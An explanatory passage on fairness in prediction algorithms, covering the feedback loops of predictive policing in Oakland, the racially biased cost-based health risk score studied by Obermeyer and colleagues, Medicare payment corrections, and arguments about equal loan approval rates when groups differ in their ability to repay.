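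Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American sellers of such software. The algorithm adapts a model of earthquakes, in which each shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. The predicted crime rate in a grid square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over the times tᵢ of past recorded crimes. The number θ is how many further crimes each crime triggers on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Police then patrol the squares with the highest predictions.

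The formula does not include race, but in a segregated city the location of a crime carries much of the same information. PredPol said that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found in other systems (The Markup, 2021). Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. It would also have targeted poor households disproportionately.

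No officer in Oakland acted on these predictions. The city's police turned down predictive policing, according to Motherboard's *minority retort why oakland police turned down predictive policing*. The study therefore shows what one algorithm would have done with one city's drug records, and its findings depend on how accurate the estimate of drug use is. In her summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum mentions the assumption that drug users commit their drug crimes where they live.

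### How patrols produce their own evidence

The figure of twice the white rate does not account for any effect of the patrols on the records. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data used for later predictions. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

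Suppose districts A and B have equal numbers of drug offences, but because of past patrols the police have recorded 60 in A and 40 in B. If they now divide their time in the same proportion, about 60 of the next 100 records will come from A, because officers find offences where they patrol. The split is still 60 to 40, but it is now based on twice as much data. If the police instead send everyone to the district with the higher count, all 100 new records will come from A, and its share will rise to 80%.

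Ensign and colleagues model the process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day they draw a ball, send the only officer to the district of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When the districts have equal crime rates, the police never learn this, because each district's long-run share of patrols is random, with an average equal to its share of the balls at the start.

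The result is worse when the rates differ even slightly. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the patrols eventually all go to the second district, although it has only 52% of the crime. This happens because a visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit more likely.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. In the comparison of Oakland's busiest region with the random one, the busiest region should get 61% of patrols. If the data consist only of what officers discover, its share goes to 100%. If reports and discoveries count equally and residents report accurately, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives about 66%. Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so the loop is especially dangerous in predicting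 drug crime.

Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest, can also create a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PredPol's method over 300 simulated days in Baltimore and found feedback in both. PredPol's method usually produced the smaller racial gap over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some simulations that used all types of crime, the excess patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the group harmed by the loop depends on the city's records and the type of crime.

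### Why unequal patrols give residents a complaint

Lum and Isaac cite research linking heavy police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health, and they note that more contact with police creates more opportunities for police violence. These harms fall on people who don't use drugs as well as those who do. Someone who suffers more of them than others can ask for a reason. The obvious reason would be that people in her group commit more of the offences the police are looking for. If they don't, she has a moral claim not to receive more police attention than anyone else.

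This argument is stronger in one way than the argument about biased hiring tests. An employer who hires extra women at random may still miss the women the test wronged. But patrols burden everyone in a neighbourhood, so the police can relieve all its residents by sending fewer patrols, without having to find out who is innocent.

The argument holds even if drug use differs slightly between Black and white people. *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests* (Mitchell and Caudy, 2015) cites a 2009 national survey in which 10.9% of Black people and 8.9% of white people reported using illegal drugs in the past month. Black teenagers usually report less use than white teenagers. Since 1990, however, the Black arrest rate for drugs has averaged about 4.5 times the white rate. A difference of about a fifth in drug use might justify a small difference in patrols, but it cannot justify twice as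 many patrols.

### Whether similar use means similar offending

Police rarely see people using drugs at home. They are more likely to notice people dealing, buying or carrying drugs in public, so groups with similar drug use could still differ in the behaviour that leads to arrest.

*Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compares enforcement against Black and white people in more than 2,000 counties. It divides each group's recorded marijuana incidents by an estimate of that group's illegal activity. When activity was measured by days of use, the Black enforcement rate was more than twice the white rate in about 70% of counties. The share fell to about 28%, or 574 counties, when only days of buying marijuana in public were counted. Among male users aged 18 to 25 above the poverty line, 35% of Black users and 20%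 of white users bought in public.

Public buying therefore accounts for part of the disparity, but it is less clear that it justifies it. Butcher and colleagues conclude that enforcement focuses on activities that are more visible, not more illegal. People with a private place to buy and smoke marijuana break the same law with less risk of arrest. A police chief could answer that street dealing disturbs the neighbours and private dealing doesn't. That would justify sending officers where residents complain about dealing, but not treating past arrests as a measure of drug crime.

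Differences in dealing explain even less of the gap in drug arrests between Black and white people. In a survey that followed almost 9,000 young Americans from 1997, 16% of Black respondents said they had sold drugs, compared with 22% of white respondents. Using this survey, Mitchell and Caudy could not explain about 85% of the arrest gap, even after accounting for drug use, selling, other crimes and living in an inner-city neighbourhood with gangs. Their later study, *Race Differences in Drug Offending and Drug Distribution Arrests* (2017), found that differences in offending and neighbourhood also do not explain why Black people face a higher risk of arrest for dealing.

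Mitchell and Caudy say their results are consistent with police bias but do not prove it, since they had no direct measure of bias. All these studies also rely on what people admit to in surveys. Butcher and colleagues mention evidence that Black respondents may under-report drug use more than white respondents do, but they think the difference is too small to account for the disparities. The claim that the groups offend equally is well supported for drug use and dealing, but less so for buying in public.

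### Why the argument does not carry over to violent crime

The argument that relies on equal rates of offending fails for violent crime. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) cites an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones. Victims and witnesses report many of these crimes, so the records depend less on where officers patrol than drug arrest records do. A police force that equalised patrols would ignore a largely real difference in violent crime.

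Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, show how much accuracy would be lost by equalizing patrols across groups. They fitted a model like PredPol's to reports of assault, robbery, burglary and car theft in Indianapolis, with a penalty for unequal patrols. If pₘ is the amount of patrol per member of group m, the penalty is proportional to the sum of (pₘ − pₖ)² over all pairs of groups m and k. The penalty is zero when every group receives the same amount of patrol per person, as independence requires.

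Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents 2 to 4 times as much. With it, patrols for robbery and car theft were nearly equal, and patrols for assault and burglary were 20% to 35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents. But the model without the penalty scored 30% to 250% higher on a measure of how much crime the patrolled areas contained for their size. Wheeler, in *New preprint* (2018), also expects a steep loss from matching patrols to each group's share of the population. In his hypothetical example, the number of crimes falls from 30 to 17.

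The lost accuracy matters to victims. Mohler and colleagues warn that if minority neighbourhoods really suffer more crime, the penalty moves police away from the people who need them. Two of them co-founded PredPol, which gave them an interest in the unpenalised method, but the warning follows from the arithmetic. Patrols can both burden and protect the same people. An innocent resident of a violent neighbourhood can object to searches and rough treatment, but equal patrols might leave her less safe.

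### Independence or different data

For drug crime, the police could enforce independence, correct the arrest records or stop using them.

Independence would remove the overall racial disparity in patrols but would not correct the predictions. The algorithm could still send all the patrols allocated to Black residents to the same few blocks of West Oakland. A police force could also equalise patrol rates by adding patrols in white neighbourhoods, which would not help residents of West Oakland. Equal patrols need not lead to equal arrests either. *Blacks face higher risk of drug arrests in White neighborhoods* (Fielding-Miller, Davidson and Raj, 2016) reports a disparity that moving officers to white areas could worsen.

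Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data. If police go to district A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time, an analyst should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If the crime rates are equal, officers find nine crimes in A for every one in B, and the analyst keeps equal numbers from each. In simulations with Oakland's data, this brought the predictions close to the correct shares. The method works without assuming that the groups are equal, but it assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice an offence in either district, which is false if people in A deal on the street and people in B deal indoors. It also cannot correct for officers who arrest Black people for things they overlook in others.

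The simplest remedy is to avoid predicting drug crime from arrests. PredPol advised its customers against the practice, although Butcher and colleagues cite evidence that some did it anyway. Oakland would lose little by giving up these predictions, because if drug use is almost uniform, a forecast of where it occurs adds little to a map of where people live.

Crimes that victims report are a better basis for prediction. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a field trial in Los Angeles that used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received a map from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested were about the same either way. Arrests roughly doubled in the small areas the algorithm picked, but those areas also had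 more crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and the trial has other limits. It did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it cannot show whether arrests were biased on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. Crime reports can be biased too. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which the models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom reported crimes, whatever the actual crime rate there.

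Dropping arrest data seems the better remedy for errors in predicting drug crime because it removes their cause. Independence is still useful as a check. If a police force stops using the algorithm but still sends its officers to West Oakland out of habit, comparing patrol rates will reveal it.

### Evidence that depends on injustice

Even if a police force had only accurate records of violent crime, many people would still object to sending extra patrols to Black neighbourhoods on the basis of past crimes there. Loi and colleagues try to explain this by comparing two systems. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the scene. Both systems send police to minority neighbourhoods more often and expose innocent people there to mistaken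 stops, yet the predictive system seems less fair.

According to Loi and colleagues, statistical tests do not explain why acting on predictions seems worse than acting on footage. Even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on a prediction, so that both systems produced equal rates of false alarms, the predictions would still seem worse. The fact that predictions compound an earlier injustice does not explain the difference either, because acting on the footage also compounds it.

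Their own explanation is a counterfactual test. Before acting on evidence, someone should ask whether it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. This means identifying what links the evidence to the crime, checking whether that link is part of an injustice, and if so, imagining the injustice gone. In a just society, footage would still show who committed a robbery, but past crime rates would often lose their predictive value, because crime clusters in some neighbourhoods as a result of segregation, lack of investment and poverty. If evidence fails the test, the police should be more cautious about using it to impose burdens.

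Some predictions pass the test because they would also hold in a just society. Pickpockets would still gather at busy stations, and several break-ins on one street would still be a reason to expect another. Evidence that fails the test can still support help instead of punishment. If injustice explains why a neighbourhood has more crime, Loi and colleagues see that as an additional reason to pay for street lighting or mediation there.

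A decision can satisfy independence and still fail the counterfactual test. Suppose a city sends equal patrols per Black and per white resident, but within each group concentrates them on districts that it had unjustly deprived of investment. This satisfies independence because the selection rates are equal, but it fails the counterfactual test because the injustice makes those districts' crime records informative. Conversely, if violent crime is more common in Black neighbourhoods, the evenly spaced cameras violate independence but pass the counterfactual test.

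Oakland's drug arrests have a more basic fault, which is that they are poor evidence of actual drug use. That is reason enough to reject them without imagining a just society. The counterfactual test matters most when the records are accurate, because biased measurement is then no longer an argument for independence.

It is hard to know what crime would look like without segregation. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that it is easy to have for footage and fingerprints. For crime records the answer may be a matter of degree, since some crimes would cluster in any society. The test also does not settle how cautious a police chief should be when the records accurately predict shootings. Loi and colleagues add that residents may experience police as helpful neighbours or as an outside force. If patrols help residents, the injustice behind the data is a reason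 to send more of them.

### How police use prediction now

American police still use predictions of where crime will occur. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have used such tools since about 2018, without first studying their likely long-term effects in the city. *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), an overview from the think tank R Street Institute, describes the results of place-based prediction as mixed but its careful use as promising.

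Other systems pick out people. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report by the news site 404 Media about units of the US Border Patrol that analyse Americans' financial activity. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime. An auditor testing such a system for independence would compare how often it leads to stops of people in each group, rather than where officers patrol.

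British police are also expanding their use of data. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes tools under development with the software company Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones. Hutchinson's *Fighting crime with code* (2026) reports that police in Bedfordshire are using AI and vans with facial recognition cameras to try to stop violent crime. A van differs from the evenly spaced cameras in the philosophers' example because police choose where to park it. If they decide based on past crime records, their choice of whom to film may fail the counterfactual test even if the footage passes it.

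## A health-care risk score that used cost to stand for need

In Oakland, biased arrest records made groups with similar drug use look very different. Records can also understate a real difference, in which case enforcing independence makes decisions worse. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this fault in a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care.

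### The programme and the score

Many American health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, such as someone with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. The programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems look for the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, they applied risk scores for this purpose to about 200 million people a year.

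Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They counted each year of a patient's records separately, which gave 11,929 Black and 88,080 white patient-years. The score predicted a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs. It did not use race. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. It asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th.

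At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Yet the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Black patients at the median score later had costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. The score therefore came close to satisfying sufficiency when the outcome was cost, but failed it when the outcome was health.

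### Why equally sick patients cost less

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests they often got care late.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty is one cause, because poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or get time away from work and children. Race may also matter directly, because some doctors judge Black patients' pain differently and many Black patients distrust the health system after past abuses. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with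 a Black doctor accepted more preventive care. The study of the score did not measure how much each cause contributes.

The error came from treating spending as a measure of need, though the spending records themselves may have been accurate. A woman who could not get to a specialist last year looks cheap to treat, so she gets a low score and may miss the programme that would have helped her get there. Since the score did not use race, a legal challenge would probably rely on disparate impact, the idea that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. Disparate impact is the subject of a 2026 rule from the US health department.

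### What equal selection rates would have done

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the score already selected them more often than white patients. They were sicker on average, with 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20, so their average costs were higher even though less was spent on each of them than on equally sick white patients. An auditor who checked only for independence would have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

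Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score had wrongly left out. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of patients above the cut-off who were Black rose to 46.5%.

The table applies these shares to 300 places and 10,000 patients, of whom 1,193 are Black, as in the sample.

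| | Black share of places | Places for Black patients | Black selection rate | White selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 11.9% | 36 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Original cost score | 17.7% | 53 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Simulated swaps by health | 46.5% | 140 | 11.7% | 1.8% |

Independence would have taken away about a third of the places that Black patients had, when they already had too few.

The 46.5% figure probably overstates what a real score could achieve. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance. The swaps also brought in only Black patients, although a white patient below the cut-off could be sicker than someone above it. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a new score to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the top 3% of patients were Black. Both figures are far above 12%, so independence would have been a mistake either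 way.

Measurement bias does not justify independence here, because the groups' true needs differ. The original rule that Hertweck and colleagues discuss gets this right, but their extended rule does not. Suppose that Black and white people are born with equal prospects of good health, and that unjust circumstances later make Black people sicker. The groups then have equal potential, and there is both measurement bias and unjust life's bias, so the extended rule calls for equal selection rates. That would take places from the people the injustice harmed. (Hertweck and colleagues' invented example about prenatal treatment also turns on need.)

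The extended rule is more plausible for jobs than for medicine. Injustice that leaves people less qualified makes them less likely to be hired, but injustice that makes people sicker gives them a stronger claim to treatment. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that whether a distribution is fair depends on people's moral claims to the benefit as well as on what caused the inequality. They observe that enforcing independence implies that all groups are, on average, equally deserving of the decision. If one group is sicker, that assumption is false for a programme meant for the sickest patients.

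The real gap in need was larger than the gap in predicted cost, so Yeom and Tschantz's α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real, would have to be greater than 1 here.

Comparing selection rates could still have caught a worse score. If Black patients are known to be sicker and a score selects them less often than white patients, something is wrong. But a higher selection rate for Black patients does not show that the score is fair to them.

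### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues recommend changing only the target, and say that removing the statistical connection between predictions and race is unnecessary. To test the effect of the target, they trained three scores in the same way, all without race as an input. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

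| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The score for chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for about two-fifths more of the illness and a quarter less of the spending than those selected by the cost score. The share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled. By the independence criterion, however, the new target was worse, because it widened the gap between the groups' selection rates. With the sample's mix of patients, the cost score would select 3.5% of Black patients and 2.9% of white patients, while the score for chronic conditions would select 6.7% and 2.5%.

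The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company to test a target that combined health with cost. With this target, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped this first experiment would lead to a better product.

Doctors had corrected little of the bias. They made most of the enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

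Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the case using artificial records that the original researchers had generated from the real ones. They converted the commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient would have. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost the same as the actual average of 1.36. But the predictions were too low for the sickest third of patients and too high for the rest.

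The average combines two problems for Black patients. About half of them were in the sickest third, compared with a third of white patients, so an error that affected the sickest patients of both races affected a larger share of Black patients. Within that third, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. Correcting the score for the sickest patients in general would address the first problem but could leave the second.

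Modenesi and colleagues also trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions. Predicting conditions instead of cost narrowed the racial gap in errors by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model had also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. The switch removed that difference too, although nobody had set out to correct it, and a rule that equalised selection rates by race would not have been designed to do so.

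### Choosing between imperfect measures of need

A count of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it also differs from need. It gives mild and severe illnesses equal weight and includes only diagnosed conditions. Black patients in the study were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94. Doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them, so the count may still understate their need.

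Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, suggest judging such measures with tests that social scientists use to check whether a number matches the thing it is meant to represent. Several of these tests apply to cost:

- **Content validity** asks whether a measure captures what it is supposed to and nothing else. Cost does poorly because it reflects access to care as well as health.
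- **Predictive validity** asks whether a measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Cost does poorly here too, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.
- **Discriminant validity** asks whether a measure is picking up something else. Jacobs and Wallach see a warning in the fact that only 18% of the patients selected were Black, given how large racial differences in health are.
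- **Consequential validity** asks what happens when people act on the measure. Here, using cost widened existing differences in health.

The 18% figure is weak evidence by itself because it is higher than the Black share of the sample. It looks like a fault only to someone who knows how much sicker the Black patients were. Comparing health at equal scores is much more informative.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is more skeptical of validity tests and argues that a conventional one would have accepted cost as a measure of need. The result depends largely on how the test is run. Sicker patients generally cost more, so cost looks like a good measure of need across all patients. The problem appears when Black and white patients with the same predicted cost are compared.

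Jacobs and Wallach also warn against checking one poor measure against another. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. That evaluation could not have shown that cost was the wrong target.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, sets three conditions for a measure of need in an audit. The measure must not be derived from the model's target, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than service use, and it must come from outside the model's input data. If no available measure qualifies, the audit should not count as a pass or a fail, and the hospital should look for better data. By this standard, a hospital that trains a score on counts of chronic conditions cannot use those counts to show that the score is fair. It would need a more independent measure, such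 as a survey of patients' health.

Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for patients someone decided to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem in models that predict heart attacks from electrocardiograms. When hospitals record an outcome only for selected patients, a model can seem able to predict that outcome when it barely can.

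Emergency visits and hospital stays are closer than cost to what a care programme is meant to prevent, but they still depend on who seeks care and where. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) examined a model that predicts these events instead of cost. Among patients with the same predicted use of emergency departments, Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients used them more than white patients did.

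A score's inputs matter as well as its target, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of inputs using this same case. Past spending, for example, helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who gets care easily, so adding it can make a score better at predicting cost but worse at finding need.

A hospital can compare prediction targets before it builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as targets, using records from only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white.

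### Predicting benefit instead of need

All these targets rest on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested an alternative with 9,266 patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. All were in the top 30% for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Some clinics kept ranking these patients by risk, while others began ranking them by how much care management would reduce that risk.

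The two rankings shared only about 20% of the patients in their top thirds. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer illnesses and practical problems, such as an insurer's refusal to pay for a prescription. Sheth and colleagues estimated that the clinics that switched would have had 188 emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month without the change, and that switching reduced this by 92. The estimated reductions were 106 for white patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 65 for Black patients, but these estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference between the groups.

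Halving hospital use is a surprisingly large effect given that fewer than a third of the patients took part in the programme. The clinics were not chosen at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and may profit from the algorithm. The result needs repeating elsewhere.

Even if it holds up, a health system must still decide whether to help the patients who are worst off or those it can help most. Neither aim gives reason to expect equal selection rates. Measuring benefit by avoided hospital visits can also bring back the old bias, because someone who stays at home when ill has no visits to avoid.

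### Correcting payments to insurers

The same problem affects how the American government pays private insurers under Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Insurers receive a fixed amount for each member, based on age, diagnoses and other characteristics. The government bases the formula on past spending, so if a group has had trouble getting care, low spending on that group reduces what insurers receive for its members' future care.

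In *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) examined the records of 4.3 million people. A formula like Medicare's predicted more spending on Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients than the records showed, so by that measure, payments based on it would be too high for these groups. But Reitsma and colleagues think the recorded spending was probably too low because these patients faced barriers to care.

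They therefore changed the target to what Medicare would have spent on minority patients if it had treated them like white patients with similar characteristics. Meeting this target added $300 to $518 a year per minority patient, depending on the group. The new formulas explained 12.6% or 12.7% of the variation in spending, compared with 12.7% for the old one.

One version adds the money according to a patient's race. The other pays more for illnesses common in minority groups, so it also helps white patients who have them. Both versions use spending on white patients as the standard, although some of that spending may be wasteful or too low. The money also goes to insurers, not patients, and Reitsma and colleagues warn that other policies must stop insurers from responding in ways that prevent the money from improving care.

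## Loans when groups differ in their ability to repay

Oakland's arrest records exaggerated the difference between groups, and the hospital's cost data understated one. A lender may face a harder case, in which the records are accurate but the difference they show is unjust. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) imagines a bank whose records show that men have repaid their loans more often than women. Binns drew on German credit data in which he found a disparity of 11% in men's favour. The bank has to decide whether its lending model should reflect the difference.

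### Lenient clerks and single parents

Hertweck and colleagues take two explanations from Binns. One is that clerks are lenient towards men who pay late, which is measurement bias. The other is that single mothers face unpredictable costs, which is life's bias.

Suppose that of every 100 men and every 100 women, 70 pay on time and another 15 pay two weeks late. If clerks overlook the delay only for men, they record 85 of the men and 70 of the women as good borrowers. The groups repay equally well, so the clerks cause the whole gap. This case meets both conditions of the original rule, and equal approval rates would correct the error if the bank could tell which women had merely paid late. The bank would do better to look up the payment dates and give everyone the same two weeks' grace.

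Now suppose the clerks treat everyone alike, but only 70 women repay because more of them face unexpected bills for their children. The records again show 85 and 70, but this time they are accurate. The original rule no longer supports independence, because the groups differ in their actual ability to repay. The extended rule does support it, provided that the groups had equal potential and the circumstances that caused the gap are unjust.

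Binns treats both causes of the gap as unjust, and thinks the bank could respond to either by equalising approval rates or by adjusting individual women's records before comparing them with men's. A man might complain that he lost a loan to a less reliable woman. He is mistaken about her if the clerks caused the gap, but he may be right if single parenthood caused it, and the bank would then need to justify its decision to him in some other way.

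The two cases also affect the women differently. Weerts and colleagues point out that a loan benefits someone who can repay it and harms someone who defaults. If the bank approves 85 people in each group, all the approved women repay in the first case, but at least 15 of them default in the second. Approval rates are equal in both cases, but in the second the loans benefit the women less than they benefit the men.

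### Whether a lender may act on the effects of injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks a bank may have a reason to decide differently even if the records it relies on are accurate. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that people should avoid compounding an earlier injustice. People do this when they take the injustice or its immediate effects as their reason for acting and thereby make the harm worse. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, finds the same idea in a 1969 American ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

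Her main lending example is Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminate against Black applicants. If a lender turns him down because of his low income, the discrimination deprives him of a house as well as a better job. Replacing income with other data may not help, since discrimination may also have damaged his credit history and health and made him less likely to marry. The argument also applies to a woman whose income is low because her employer underpays women.

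The condition about reasons keeps the principle from covering every action that makes a victim worse off. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) recounts Hellman's example of someone who opens a business near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business worsens the effects of the robbery, but its owner compounds the injustice only if she opens now because of the robbery or the trouble it caused. A bank that rejects Darnell for his low income does have an effect of the injustice as its reason for acting.

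Hellman treats the injustice as a reason not to refuse him, but other considerations can outweigh it, so the bank does not have to approve him. The injustice may make a difference only for applicants who fall just short. The bank can act on its best evidence about what caused his low income and does not need proof, although the reason is weaker when the cause is less certain.

A lender could reply that it neither underpaid women nor left them to raise children alone. It lends on the condition that it is repaid, and someone it turns down is no worse off than before she applied. If she is owed help, those who wronged her should provide it, or else taxpayers. Making lenders pay would place most of the cost on those with the most disadvantaged customers, and these lenders might respond by leaving poor neighbourhoods or raising interest rates there. Public childcare and enforcement of equal pay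 would deal with the causes and also help women who never apply for a loan. Binns similarly asks whether it would be better to change unjust structures directly than to tinker with the model.

Hellman can answer part of this. She distinguishes a duty to compensate victims of injustice from a duty not to make their situation worse, and claims only that the lender has a reason not to make it worse. The lender chooses its own criteria and knows that some applicants fail them because of injustice. She accepts that a firm acting alone may lose business to less scrupulous rivals, and suggests that a law binding all lenders may be necessary. Such a law would remove the competitive disadvantage, but it would not show that lenders should bear the cost. A government could bear it instead by guaranteeing the extra loans.

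A guarantee would protect the lender but not necessarily the borrower. If she is likely to default, approving her may worsen the original harm more than refusing her would. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria to approve more Black applicants. Many of them then face foreclosure or bankruptcy and end up worse off than if the bank had turned them down.

Eidelson himself objects to unequal lending because it sustains what he calls patterned inequality, in which advantages follow lines such as race or sex. Such patterns feed stereotypes and concentrate disadvantage among people who depend on one another. His objection applies however the pattern arose, and it counts against any remedy that makes the pattern worse. He finds it more plausible than Hellman's principle. He also notes that her examples all involve harm to people who are already badly off, and many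 would object to such harm whatever its history.

Neither argument leads directly to equal approval rates. Hellman's reason concerns the particular people who suffered an injustice, but a bank that lowers its cut-off for all women will first approve those who nearly qualified already, who may have decent salaries and no children. Eidelson's argument is about results, so it supports equal approval rates only if they improve the disadvantaged group's position.

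### What happens to borrowers after approval

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model to find out when they do. Each applicant has a credit score x and repays with probability ρ(x). The bank's expected profit from lending to her is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where u₊ is its gain if she repays and u₋, a negative number, is its loss if she defaults. The loan also changes her credit score, on average by

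Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the rise after repayment and c₋ the fall after default. People whom the bank rejects keep their scores. The change in a group's average score is therefore

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the bank approves.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises her expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan expects a profit only if that chance is above 80%. It therefore rejects borrowers whose chance is between two thirds and 80%, even though loans would raise their scores on average. Liu and colleagues assume that banks are generally more cautious than borrowers need them to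 be, and prove that under this assumption a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. Requiring independence can raise a group's average score by making the bank approve people in this middle range, but lowers it if the bank has to approve too many people below that range.

Suppose that of every 100 members of a minority, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank approves the applicants most likely to repay first.

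| Minority members approved, out of 100 | Chance that the last ones approved will repay | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40 | 70% | +12 |
| 60 | 40% | 0 |
| 80 | 40% | −12 |

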